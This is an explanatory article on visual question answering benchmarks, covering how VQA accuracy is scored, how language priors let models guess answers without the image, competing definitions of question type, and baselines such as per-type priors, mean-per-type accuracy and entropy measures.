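# Question types and language priors in visual question answering benchmarks

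## Visual question answering and the problem of guessing without the image

Visual question answering (VQA) is an artificial intelligence task in which a system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and must answer from what the image shows. The task combines computer vision with language processing, and the same system may have to name an object, count objects or judge the weather, depending on the question. Researchers measure progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images, questions and accepted answers.

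*Visual Question Answering*, a survey of the early datasets (Kafle and Kanan, 2016), reproduces a photograph of a dog eating from a bowl on the floor. The accompanying question is "Where is the dog?", and one accepted answer is "on floor". To answer from the image, a system has to find the dog, work out what surrounds it and describe the relation in a word or two. But it would get the same credit for saying "on floor" without looking, simply because that is a plausible answer for dogs in general.

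### Collecting the 2015 dataset

Much of the later research builds on a dataset from 2015. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, started from 204,721 photographs in Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that usually contain several objects. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, they had three different workers write one question each for every photograph, which gave 614,163 questions. (The dataset also has a smaller part with clip-art scenes, which most later work leaves aside.)

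In pilot studies, Agrawal and colleagues asked workers for questions that a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot" would have trouble answering, and the robot version drew the most interesting and diverse ones. The final instructions described a robot that could already name objects, recognise scenes and read people's expressions, and told workers to "stump this smart robot" with something any human could easily answer while looking at the picture. Workers also saw the questions already written for the photograph, so that they would ask something else. The instructions explicitly told them to write questions that require the image, so the researchers knew about the danger of guessing from the start and tried to prevent it.

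Ten workers other than the person who asked the question then answered it. They were told to reply with a brief phrase and not to give opinions, and 89% of the answers are a single word.

### Scoring an answer

People disagree even about simple pictures, so the benchmark has no single correct answer to compare with. It uses the ten human answers instead:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

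Here *n* is the number of annotators who gave exactly the system's answer. The answer gets full marks if at least three annotators gave it.

For the dog, the ten answers include "eating out of his bowl", "feeding station", "inside", "near food bowl" and "floor". Only "on floor" occurs twice, so a system that answers "on floor" scores 0.67. One that answers "inside" scores 0.33, and one that answers "kitchen" scores 0, even if the dog is in a kitchen. No answer to this question can get full marks. Before matching, the scoring software puts everything in lower case, removes articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits. "The floor" therefore counts as "floor", but not as "on floor".

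Published scores differ slightly from what the formula alone gives. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the software applies the formula to every set of nine of the ten annotators and averages the results. It does this to score machines the same way as human annotators, whose answers can only be compared with those of the other nine. If two annotators match the machine's answer, eight of the ten sets include both and give 2/3, the other two include only one and give 1/3, and the average is 0.60.

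| Annotators who match the system | Bare formula | Average over sets of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

The formula allows for differences in wording, but it also rewards guesses. If eight annotators say "yes" and two say "no", a system that answers "no" scores 0.67 under the bare formula. Kafle and Kanan found that for more than 13% of yes/no questions, more than three annotators said "yes" and more than three said "no", so either answer earns the maximum score. They also calculated that a system that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71%, although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them. For 59% of "why" questions, no three annotators gave the same answer, so no system can earn full marks on them. VQA accuracy is therefore not exactly the percentage of questions a system gets right, and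 it is best compared with other scores on the same dataset.

In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, people who saw the photograph scored 83.30%, while people who saw only the question scored 40.81%. Most of the latter score came from yes/no questions, on which they scored 67.60%. They scored about 21% on questions that called for neither yes/no nor a number. Agrawal and colleagues reasonably concluded that common sense cannot replace the picture. Still, people who never saw the picture scored about half as much as those who did, even though the question writers had been told to make the picture necessary.

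### Guessing from the question

A machine can do better than those people because it can learn the dataset's most common answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. Among the questions in the 2015 dataset that start with "What sport is", the correct answer is "tennis" 41% of the time. A program that always answered "tennis" to these questions would get about four in ten right without seeing the images, but it would also answer "tennis" for a picture of a baseball game.

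A language prior is a regularity that links the wording of questions to their answers and so lets a system answer without using the image. Some language priors reflect the world. Kafle and Kanan counted 73 cases of the question "What color are the trees?", and the majority answer was "green" in 70 of them. Others come from the way the data was collected. The workers who wrote the questions were looking at the photograph, and people tend to ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture when there is one. As a result, questions that begin "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time, according to Goyal and colleagues.

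Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not be enough to prevent guessing. Even if exactly half of all yes/no answers were "yes", questions about clocks could still nearly always have the answer "yes", and questions that begin "Is the man standing", for which Goyal and colleagues found "no" in 69% of cases, could still lean towards "no". Someone guessing from the question alone could use both patterns. How well this works depends on how much the answers to a given question vary.

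A high score can hide this because of how datasets are divided. Developers normally split a dataset at random into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set, used only to measure its performance. The 2015 dataset has 248,349 training questions, 121,512 validation questions for checks during development, and 244,302 test questions. The split stops a model from succeeding by memorising particular examples, but not by relying on language priors, because both sets come from the same source and share the same patterns. If "tennis" is the usual answer in training, it will also be the usual answer in the test.

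Researchers can measure this effect with a question-only model, which is trained on questions and their answers and then tested, all without access to the images. Goyal and colleagues built theirs on nearly the same design as a full VQA model but left out the visual input, so the difference between the two scores indicates how much the full model gains from the image. The question-only score by itself shows how much of the benchmark can be answered by informed guessing. In the 2015 experiments, the best such model scored about 50%, well above people who answered without seeing the images, though the two figures come from different portions of the test data.

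The "tennis" program uses what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. In VQA, a shortcut is any rule that gives right answers on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. The language prior is a property of the data, and the shortcut is the rule a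 model uses to exploit it. A shortcut can also depend on the image, as it did in the star-and-moon network, and testing a question-only model would not reveal it.

Guessing well is arguably part of intelligence, and a person who cannot make out the trees would also say "green", but the guess should give way when the picture contradicts it. Kafle and Kanan tested whether it does on the winning system of the 2016 VQA competition, which scored about 83% on the dataset's yes/no questions. They asked it, in three wordings, whether there were people in the photograph, and chose the photographs so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. Its accuracy over 115,542 questions was 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from chance. They attributed this to bias in the training data, reasoning that such a model is capable of detecting a person. That explanation is plausible, though the experiment does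 not isolate the cause.

There is a mathematical reason why ordinary training does not cure the habit. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. Write *A* for the answer, *Q* for the question and *V* for the image, and let *H* stand for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer remains. Under the usual training loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability, the image-ignoring model is worse by exactly

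$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

This difference is how much the image reduces the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. When the question nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero, and training barely rewards the model for using the image.

The problem seen in the systems of 2015 persists in vision-language models, which are large language models that also take images as input, but its extent varies widely between benchmarks. For 46% of the questions in the ten datasets that Ahmed and colleagues used, at least one of five current models answered correctly without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built to resist guessing, on which the scores of six models with downloadable weights fell to between 1% and 9% without the image.

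### The benchmarks compared

Four benchmarks besides the 2015 dataset appear often in work on this problem. VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues' successor to that dataset, keeps the COCO photographs and everyday questions and has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. It matches most questions with two similar photographs that call for different answers.

*Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextVQA, which has 45,336 questions about 28,408 photographs of scenes containing text, such as billboards and traffic signs. Answering the questions requires reading that text, for instance to give a licence number or the brand of a box of crayons.

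Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (2020) introduced *DocVQA*, a dataset of 50,000 questions about 12,767 page images. The pages come from an archive of tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical industry documents, most of them dating from 1960 to 2000. The questions typically ask for a date, a title or an amount, and workers copied the answers word for word from the page.

*VisualMRC* (Tanaka, Nishida and Yoshida, 2021) uses 10,197 images cut from screenshots of web pages. Its 30,562 questions are about the text on the page, and workers answered them in their own words, often in a full sentence.

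Papers that introduce visual question answering datasets commonly describe the questions by their first one to four words. Agrawal and colleagues charted these openings in the 2015 dataset and remarked on their "surprising variety". Tanaka and colleagues report that 42.0% of VisualMRC questions start with "what", against 78.2% in TextVQA and 68.1% in DocVQA, and present this as a sign that their questions are more varied. Such figures are easy to compute and compare, but they don't show whether a system could answer the questions without looking at the images. For example, 0.81% of the questions in the 2015 dataset open with "what sport", and a reader couldn't work out from that figure that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of them.

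## What counts as a question type

Researchers use "question type" in several senses, so the number of types in a dataset depends on the definition. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, list three types for the 2015 dataset, based on the form of the answer. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, count 65 in VQA v2, based on the opening words of the question. VQA v2 took its list of these types unchanged from the 2015 dataset.

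### Four schemes with one name

In work on language priors, a question's type usually means the class given by its opening words, and the term has that meaning below unless another scheme is named. The annotation files for the 2015 dataset and VQA v2 have a field called "question_type", which VQA's download page defines by the first few words of the question. Agrawal and colleagues chose the openings from the training questions and made sure each had at least 30 examples.

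Some openings on the list contain others, such as "what is", "what is the" and "what is the man". Each question goes to the longest one that fits, so "What is the man doing with the horse?" counts as "what is the man" and not as "what is". One of the 65 labels is "none of the above", which takes in questions such as "Where are these bicycles chained at?" The share of an opening therefore depends on the list. In a table that cuts openings at one or two words, Agrawal and colleagues give "what is" 13.84% of the questions. Under the longer list its share has to be smaller, because "what is the" takes many of them away. (Researchers have also used the 65 types to re-split VQA data so that the usual answers differ between training and test.)

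The same files have a second field for the answer type, which is "yes/no", "number" or "other". In the 2015 dataset, 38.37% of questions have yes/no answers and 12.31% have numbers, which leaves about half for "other". These labels describe the form of the answer, not the ability needed to answer the question. *Visual Question Answering with Prior Class Semantics* (2020) points out that some number questions in VQA v2 are about an animal's age, the time on a clock or the size of a television rather than a count.

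Kafle and Kanan considered three answer types too coarse to show what a system can do. For their dataset, the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC), they sorted questions into 12 categories by the skill needed to answer them. They did most of the sorting by rule. A colour question taken from an older dataset had to contain the word "color" and have a common colour as its answer. A counting question had to begin with "How many" and have a whole number from 1 to 16 as its answer. The skill labels are therefore based on wording and answers, not on observing how people or systems solve the questions.

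In DocVQA, a question's type is the kind of material that holds the answer. Mathew and colleagues had workers tag each question, and *Document Visual Question Answering Challenge 2020* (2020) lists the nine tags: figure, form, table/list, layout, running text, photograph, handwritten, yes/no and other. "Form" means a label with a value next to it, and "layout" means that the reader has to use positions on the page, for instance to find a title. A question can have several tags, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. For example, "What is the date written next to RSM approval?" has both "form" and "handwritten" because someone filled in the date by hand on a printed form. The "yes/no" tag doesn't quite fit with the others, since it describes the answer rather than where to find it.

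The field names in the data files make these schemes easy to confuse. VQA stores a question's opening words in "question_type", while DocVQA stores its tags in "question_types", a field that the evaluation toolkit EvalScope still includes.

Here is one DocVQA question, "How many boxed illustrations are there?", under all four schemes. The accepted answer is 9.

| Scheme | What decides the label | Label |
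|---|---|---|
| Opening | The longest listed opening that fits | how many |
| Answer type | The form of the answer | number |
| Skill (TDIUC) | The task, judged from wording and answer | counting |
| Place of evidence (DocVQA) | The material that holds the answer | figure, most naturally |

The labels agree closely here, as expected for "how many". They agree less closely for the question about the handwritten date, because it opens with "what is the", which could introduce almost anything, and TDIUC has no category for reading text on a page.

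Some other datasets keep the schemes separate. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) has separate labels for how hard a question seems, which parts of the page it depends on, and whether the answer is a date, a number or a proper name. *DOCBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for systems that read long documents, classes 22.1% of its questions but only 17.3% of its answers as yes/no, so at least some of its yes/no questions must have a different kind of expected answer.

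### Making and reading a sunburst chart

Papers often show the openings as a sunburst chart, which consists of rings around a common centre, each divided into arcs. To make one, a researcher puts the questions in lower case, removes the punctuation and splits them into words. Lower case matters because some datasets contain both "What is the" and "what is the", which a program would otherwise count separately. The researcher then counts how many questions share the same first word, the same first two words, and so on, usually up to four. Take these eight questions from VQA v2:

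- What is the ground made of?
- What is the yellow drink?
- What is on the ground?
- What color is the frisbee?
- Is there grass?
- Is there a boy?
- How many bins?
- Which building is the tallest?

| Words counted | Result |
|---|---|
| First word | what 4, is 2, how 1, which 1 |
| First two | what is 3, is there 2, what color 1, how many 1, which building 1 |
| First three | what is the 2, six others 1 each |

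The innermost ring shows the first word of each question, and each later word sits directly outside the words before it. An arc's angle is proportional to the share of questions with that opening, regardless of their answers. "What" opens four of the eight questions, so its arc covers 180 degrees. In the next ring, "is" covers 135 of those degrees and "color" covers the other 45.

Agrawal and colleagues charted a random sample of 60,000 questions and left the areas for words white when their share was too small to show. *GQA* (2019), which introduced a dataset of automatically generated questions, did the same. A large white area in the outer rings therefore usually means that the questions continue in many different ways, none of them common. Short questions can also leave gaps, because a question like "Is there grass?" has no fourth word.

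A dataset's questions can open with many different words and still be repetitive. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) describes a dataset of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Of its questions, 27.88% start with a word that opens fewer than 5% of all questions, compared with 13.4% in a sample of VQA v2. VizWiz is much more varied by this measure, but its most common question is "What is this?"

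### Hard cases for the opening words

Questions that begin with "what" can involve very different tasks. Kafle and Kanan give a sample question for 11 of their 12 skills, and eight of the samples begin with "what", from "What color is the man's tie?" to "What object can be used to break glass?" The samples that begin with "how" include both "How many horses are there?" and "How is she feeling?"

Longer openings help identify the kind of answer, but only up to a point. "What color is the" almost guarantees a colour as the answer, but "What is the" is much less specific. In VQA v2 it introduces questions about a drink, a building material and a licence number, and in DocVQA about dates, titles, amounts and names. Colour questions are also split across types. "What 2 colors are on the front of the train?" falls under plain "what" because the list has no longer opening that matches it.

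Questions about the same fact can also have different types. One VQA v2 photograph has two questions about a motorcycle's number plate, "What is the license number?" and "What letter and 3 numbers are on the tag?" The most common answer to both is "sv-6260", but the first question's type is "what is the" and the second's is "what". Rewording can change the answer type too. "Can you see a green frisbee?" and "What color is the frisbee?" can both test whether a system recognises that the frisbee is green, but the first has only two likely answers to guess from.

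A question's opening words can suggest the wrong kind of answer. "Is this a motorcycle or bike?" has the type "is this a", which suggests a yes/no answer, but six annotators answered "motorcycle" and four answered "bike". In DocVQA, a question that starts "If the request needs to be warehoused" goes on to ask what someone should do, so counting questions by first word puts a "what" question under "if". And "Mention the ZIP code written?" has no question word.

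Adding up openings can also miss part of a category. *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022) lists the most common openings in VQA v2, and those that call for a yes or no, such as "is the" and "does the", add up to 29.2% of questions. But over 37% of questions are yes/no questions, according to *Visual Question Answering with Prior Class Semantics*. The rest presumably have rarer openings.

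Translation also changes the types. In German, "What color is the bus?" becomes "Welche Farbe hat der Bus?", which opens with the word for "which". The usual French version, "De quelle couleur est le bus ?", opens with a preposition. A Mandarin speaker would normally name the bus first and put the question word later. The image and the correct answer stay the same, so the share of "what" questions in a dataset partly reflects its language and the habits of the people who wrote the questions.

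### How the mix of types affects a score

The mix of types matters for another reason, which applies under any scheme that gives each question exactly one type. Ordinary accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the individual types, and the weights are the types' shares of the questions:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \sum_t \frac{n_t}{N}\, a_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of test questions of type *t*, $N$ is the total number of test questions, and $a_t$ is the system's accuracy on type *t*. Suppose a system has the same accuracy on each answer type in two benchmarks, A and B, which differ only in their mix:

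| Answer type | System's accuracy | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Number | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Other | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **71%** | **52%** |

In benchmark A the total is 54 + 5 + 12 = 71, and in benchmark B it is 18 + 10 + 24 = 52. The system has the same accuracy on each question type in both benchmarks, but its total scores differ by 19 points. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that B has harder questions, or that a system scoring 71% on A is better than another scoring 60% on B.

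The mix of question types also affects which improvements are worth making for a developer who wants higher overall accuracy. Kafle and Kanan note that on the 2015 dataset, a 15% improvement on questions beginning with "Is" or "Are" would raise overall accuracy by more than 5%, while answering every "Why" and "Where" question correctly would add only 4.1%. That figure equals the combined share of "Why" and "Where" questions in Agrawal and colleagues' table, so a system that already answers some correctly would gain less.

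### TDIUC's alternative measures

TDIUC has 1,654,167 questions, and Kafle and Kanan generated more than three quarters of them automatically from the object labels in COCO. The categories differ enormously in size:

| Category | Questions | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 657,134 | 2 |
| Absurd | 366,654 | 1 |
| Colour | 195,564 | 16 |
| Counting | 164,762 | 16 |
| Subordinate object recognition | 93,555 | 385 |
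| Scene recognition | 66,706 | 83 |
| Positional reasoning | 38,326 | 1,300 |
| Sport recognition | 31,644 | 12 |
| Other attributes | 28,676 | 625 |
| Activity recognition | 8,530 | 13 |
| Sentiment | 2,095 | 54 |
| Utility and affordance | 521 | 187 |

Subordinate object recognition questions ask, for example, what kind of furniture or animal is in the image. Utility and affordance questions ask what one could do with an object. Absurd questions ask about an object that isn't in the image, and the correct answer is always "does not apply". Absurd and object presence questions together make up 62% of the dataset.

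Kafle and Kanan's remedy was to compute the accuracy for each category separately and then average the results, which they call mean-per-type accuracy (MPT). With $T$ types, the arithmetic and harmonic versions are

$$\text{arithmetic MPT} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \qquad\qquad \text{harmonic MPT} = \frac{T}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} 1/a_t}$$

The system in the example above has an arithmetic MPT of 60% on both benchmarks, so the difference in mix no longer matters. Its harmonic MPT is 53.5%, because a harmonic mean gives more weight to the lowest values. A system with zero accuracy on any type gets a harmonic MPT of zero.

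MPT still rewards a system for favouring the common answers within a type. Kafle and Kanan therefore added normalised versions (N-MPT), which replace $a_t$ with an average over the different correct answers:

$$\tilde a_t = \frac{1}{K_t}\sum_{k=1}^{K_t} a_{t,k}$$

$K_t$ is the number of different correct answers within type *t*, and $a_{t,k}$ is the accuracy on questions of that type whose correct answer is *k*. For example, a program that always answers "two" is right on 36.19% of TDIUC's counting questions, but its normalised accuracy is 1/16, or 6.25%, because it scores 100% on one of the 16 possible answers and 0% on the rest.

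Kafle and Kanan trained several systems on TDIUC and scored them in all five ways. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a fairly simple network that receives the question and a summary of the whole image. NMN assembles a network from small modules to suit each question. MCB combines image and question features in a more elaborate way than the MLP, and MCB-A adds attention to give more weight to the relevant parts of the image. RAU also uses attention and answers in several steps.

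| System | Simple accuracy | Arithmetic MPT | Harmonic MPT | Arithmetic N-MPT | Harmonic N-MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 81.07 | 60.87 | 42.80 | 31.36 | 9.46 |
| NMN | 79.56 | 62.59 | 51.87 | 34.00 | 16.67 |
| MCB | 79.20 | 65.75 | 58.03 | 39.81 | 24.77 |
| MCB-A | 81.86 | 67.90 | 60.47 | 42.24 | 27.28 |
| RAU | 84.26 | 67.81 | 59.00 | 41.04 | 23.99 |

The MLP beats NMN and MCB on simple accuracy but loses to both on every other measure. Most of this discrepancy comes from the absurd questions, on which the MLP scored 95.96% and MCB scored 83.44%. Since these questions make up about 22% of the dataset, that difference accounts for roughly 2.8 points of simple accuracy, more than the MLP's entire 1.9-point lead over MCB. A model can also score high on absurd questions without using the image. A question-only model scored 96.71% on them, but only 6.77% when the same questions were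 asked about images they did fit, because it had learned to answer "does not apply" to those wordings.

The normalised scores show how much a system depends on common answers. After normalisation, MCB-A's accuracy falls from 85.54% to 23.22% on subordinate object recognition, but only from 92.77% to 75.38% on sport recognition. Rare answers might also be harder to learn, so Kafle and Kanan trained MCB only on questions whose answers occur fewer than 1,000 times. Its arithmetic MPT on such questions rose from 37.66% to 51.61%. They concluded that the model can learn rare answers but normally favours common ones. The experiment supports this, though training this way also makes the task easier because the model has fewer answers to choose from.

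### The cost of giving rare types equal weight

With MPT, the 521 utility questions count as much as the 657,134 object presence questions, so each utility question has more than a thousand times the weight of an object presence question. The published utility scores are all multiples of 1/171, which implies that only 171 of these questions are in the test set. MCB-A answered 60 of them correctly and RAU answered 54. One more correct answer adds about 0.05 points to a system's arithmetic MPT, and MCB-A leads RAU by 0.09 points on that measure, so two more correct answers would have put RAU ahead.

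Leaving out the utility category also reverses the order on arithmetic MPT, with RAU at about 71.2% and MCB-A at 70.9%. MCB-A still leads on the other three type-averaged measures without those questions, so Kafle and Kanan's preference for it has some support, but the arithmetic MPT adds very little to it. MCB's lead of almost five points over the MLP is much more reliable.

Accuracy figures for small categories need error margins. With 171 questions, the 95% margin on an accuracy of 35% is about plus or minus seven percentage points. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors that assess students' reasoning, also averages accuracy over classes regardless of size, but it reports a confidence interval for a class of only 61 cases. Normalisation makes the problem worse because it divides small categories further, by answer. Judging by the scores, the 171 utility questions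 have 82 different answers, so the accuracy for each answer is based on an average of about two questions.

Averaging over types also makes the score depend on how finely the types divide the questions. TDIUC has one category for colours and another for other attributes, so questions about attributes account for a sixth of the MPT. Merging the two would reduce that to an eleventh. The 65 openings would be a worse basis for such an average. They include "is there", "is there a", "are there" and "are there any" as separate types, so questions about whether something is present would get at least four times the weight of questions that begin with "which".

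## How well the opening words predict the answer

Someone who knows only the type of each question can do no better than to give the most common answer for that type every time. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the expected accuracy of this strategy is

$$G = \sum_t P(t)\,\max_a P(a \mid t)$$

Here $P(t)$ is the share of questions of type *t*, and $\max_a P(a \mid t)$ is the share of those questions that have the type's most common answer. A chart of question openings shows only $P(t)$, the weight of each type in this sum.

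### Two invented benchmarks

Suppose benchmark A consists mostly of "what" questions with very varied answers, while benchmark B has a more even mix of openings:

| Type | Share in A | Top answer in A | Points | Share in B | Top answer in B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 80% | 2% | 1.6 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Yes/no | 20% | 60% | 12.0 | 40% | 75% | 30.0 |
| How many | none | none | 0 | 30% | 39% | 11.7 |
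| ***G*** | | | **13.6%** | | | **44.7%** |

A guesser scores more than three times as high on B as on A, although B's openings are more varied. Part of the difference arises because B has more yes/no questions, which are easy to guess. But if B had the same mix of questions as A and kept its own top answers, $G$ would still be 23% (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 75). A paper that reported only how varied the openings are could present B as the harder benchmark.

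Kafle and Kanan guessed the most common answer in each of TDIUC's 12 skill categories and scored 51.15%. About 42 of those 51 points come from two categories. The guesses are right for all the absurd questions and for half of the object presence questions, where "yes" and "no" are equally common. If all 12 categories count equally, the same guesses score only 31.11%.

VSI-Bench, a more recent example, has over 5,000 questions about videos of indoor spaces. Its question types are eight tasks, such as counting objects or estimating the size of a room. *Thinking in Space* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, calls the same kind of baseline "Chance Level (Frequency)". *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that always giving each task's most frequent answer scores 34.0%, and that over half of the counting answers are "2". Seven of the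 12 open-source models tested in *Thinking in Space* scored below the chance baseline, even though they had the video. Without that baseline, a reader could mistake a score of 30% for a limited ability to judge space.

$G$ also depends on how finely the types divide the questions. Splitting a type in two can't lower $G$ if the guesser learns the answers from the same questions it is scored on, because it can always give both halves the old answer. If every question is its own type, $G$ is 100%, but only because the guesser has memorised the answers. The per-type prior baseline avoids this problem by taking each type's most common answer from the training set and using it on the test set.

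When a baseline is tested on separate questions, finer question types can lower its accuracy as well as raise it. *GQA* compares a coarse grouping by the kind of answer, such as colour, with a finer one that also uses the subject, such as the colour of an apple. The finer grouping raised the baseline from 28.93% to 31.31% overall but lowered it from 22.88% to 20.16% on questions about relations between objects. One likely reason is that some groups are too small to show reliably which answer is most common. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, count about 37,000 of these fine groups among some 132,000 validation questions, an average of fewer than four per group. A question-only model, which can use all the words without sorting questions into groups, scored 41.07%.

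### Measuring predictability with entropy

$G$ depends only on the most common answer to each type. Conditional entropy takes all the answers into account:

$$H(A \mid T) = -\sum_t P(t) \sum_a P(a \mid t)\,\log_2 P(a \mid t)$$

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the most common answer to a type of question is correct half the time. If a single other answer accounts for the rest, the entropy is 1 bit, but if 50 other answers share the rest equally, it is about 3.8 bits. Someone who sees only the question type and guesses the most common answer scores 50% in both cases.

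Balancing a dataset's answers doesn't prevent guessing, and entropy can quantify this problem too. If half of the questions began "Is there a" and always had the answer "yes", while the other half began "Is the man" and always had the answer "no", the answers as a whole would have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. But $H(A \mid T)$ would be zero and $G$ would be 100%. Goyal and colleagues therefore argue that a dataset needs higher entropy in $P(A \mid Q)$, the distribution of answers once the question is known, and not just in $P(A)$. In *Yin and Yang* (2015), Zhang, Goyal and colleagues had already called for this in yes/no questions about clip-art scenes.

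Entropy differs greatly among the openings from the 2015 dataset. If "yes" and "no" are the only answers, it is 0.14 bits for "Is there a clock", where 98% of answers are "yes", and 0.89 bits for "Is the man standing", where 69% are "no". Question types with many possible answers can have much higher entropies, so Kervadec and colleagues divide the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of possible answers. The result is 1 when all the answers are equally common. They treat a group of questions as imbalanced if the result is below 0.9, so "Is the man standing" would only just qualify.

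A benchmark with a high $G$ is easy to guess, but one with a low $G$ can be too, because the rest of the question can narrow down the answer further. "What color is the banana?" and "What color is the car?" have the same opening, but only the first is easy to answer without an image. In terms of entropy, $H(A \mid Q)$ can be lower than $H(A \mid T)$ but never higher.

### Baselines on the 2015 dataset

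Agrawal and colleagues published a series of baselines with their dataset, each using more information than the one before. The two networks in the table use the same design to process the question, but only the second receives the image. The last row, measured on a different part of the test data, gives the scores of people who saw only the question.

| What the answer depends on | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
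|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "yes") | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Opening (per-type prior) | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Whole question (network) | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Question and image (network) | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| Question (people) | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |

The per-type prior's 37.54% isn't exactly $G$, because VQA scoring gives partial credit, but it measures much the same thing.

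The full network scores 57.75%, which is 28.09 points more than a program that always answers "yes". The question's opening words account for 7.88 of these points, the rest of the question for 12.85, and the image for 7.36. Only about a quarter of the improvement therefore came from the image, probably much less than a reader would guess from the final score alone. This breakdown depends on the order in which the information is added and on how well a 2015 network could use an image.

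How much the opening words help depends on the answer type. On yes/no questions, they score only 0.22 points higher than always answering "yes". On number questions, they provide nearly everything the network could learn, since the per-type prior scores slightly higher than the question-only network and within a point of the network with the image. On the remaining questions, the opening words alone get less than a third of the question-only network's score, because the answer depends on later words.

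More specific openings can help with yes/no questions too. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that answers yes/no questions about clip-art scenes with the most common training answer for the question's exact first four words. Always answering "yes" scored 68.67%, the four-word program scored 75.11%, and a question-only network scored 78.90%. The first four words thus provided more than 6 of the 10 points that the network gained from language. Four words are often enough to name the object, as in "is there a fire", for which "yes" scored 97.21%. That may explain why openings helped more here than in the photograph dataset, although the images and questions also differ.

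People who saw only the question scored about three points more than the per-type prior, which gives one fixed answer for each question opening. They beat the prior on "other" questions, where the rest of the wording helped, but did worse on number questions, probably because they didn't know which numbers were common in the dataset. The question-only network beat them on all three answer types, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to the dataset in addition to anything like common sense. The comparison is imperfect because people can phrase a sensible guess differently from the accepted answers, while the network has learned the usual phrasing.

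In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016), Agrawal, Batra and Parikh tested the influence of early words by giving trained models the image but only the first part of the question. With half the question, a network much like the full one in the table reached 68% of its accuracy on complete questions, which was about 54%. For 40% of the questions, it already gave the same answer as it did to the complete question. With the image alone, its accuracy was 24%.

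### Where the image helped

Agrawal and colleagues also broke the results down by the question's opening words. They used a simpler "bag-of-words" model, which records which common words occur in the question but mostly ignores their order. It has extra inputs for the most common first, second and third words, because the researchers had noticed that those words correlate strongly with the answers.

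| Opening | Model, question only | Model, question and image | People, question and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| is the | 70.76 | 69.87 | 95.67 |
| is there | 86.50 | 86.37 | 96.43 |
| how many | 43.78 | 40.33 | 86.32 |
| what color | 33.37 | 43.53 | 86.06 |
| what animal | 23.12 | 59.70 | 92.51 |
| what sport | 37.96 | 81.12 | 95.59 |

The image added nothing to the model's accuracy on "is the" questions and lowered it by more than three points on "how many" questions. Yet these questions do need the image, since people who saw it scored 86.32% on "how many", about twice the model's score. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the result to the model's image features, which describe the scene as a whole and don't provide what such questions require. A general description of a scene makes a tennis court obvious, but not the number of people on it.

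The gap between a question-only model and a full model can be small for two reasons. The questions may be easy to guess, as with "is there", where the question-only model scored 86.50% and left little room for improvement. Or the full model may be bad at using the image, as with "how many". The scores of the question-only model and of people who can see the image help to tell these cases apart.

A model can learn to use the image even when a question's opening words strongly suggest an answer. "Tennis" is a very common answer to "What sport" questions, yet adding the image more than doubled the model's accuracy on them. "What color" questions were harder to guess without the image, but adding it helped much less.

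### How the way of collecting questions creates priors

Question writers tended to ask about things they could see. Goyal and colleagues call this "visual priming bias" and credit Zhang and colleagues with pointing it out. In the most extreme example Goyal and colleagues give, answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image, gives a VQA accuracy of 87%.

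The same habit can make "no" the usual answer. In the clip-art dataset, Zhang and colleagues found 22 questions beginning "are there leaves on", and answering "no" to all of them scored 98.18%. Many scenes have trees full of leaves, but people only asked about the leaves when they were missing. Other priors come from the images. The clip-art library has no rain or open doors, so the answer to "Is it raining?" and "Is the door open?" is always "no".

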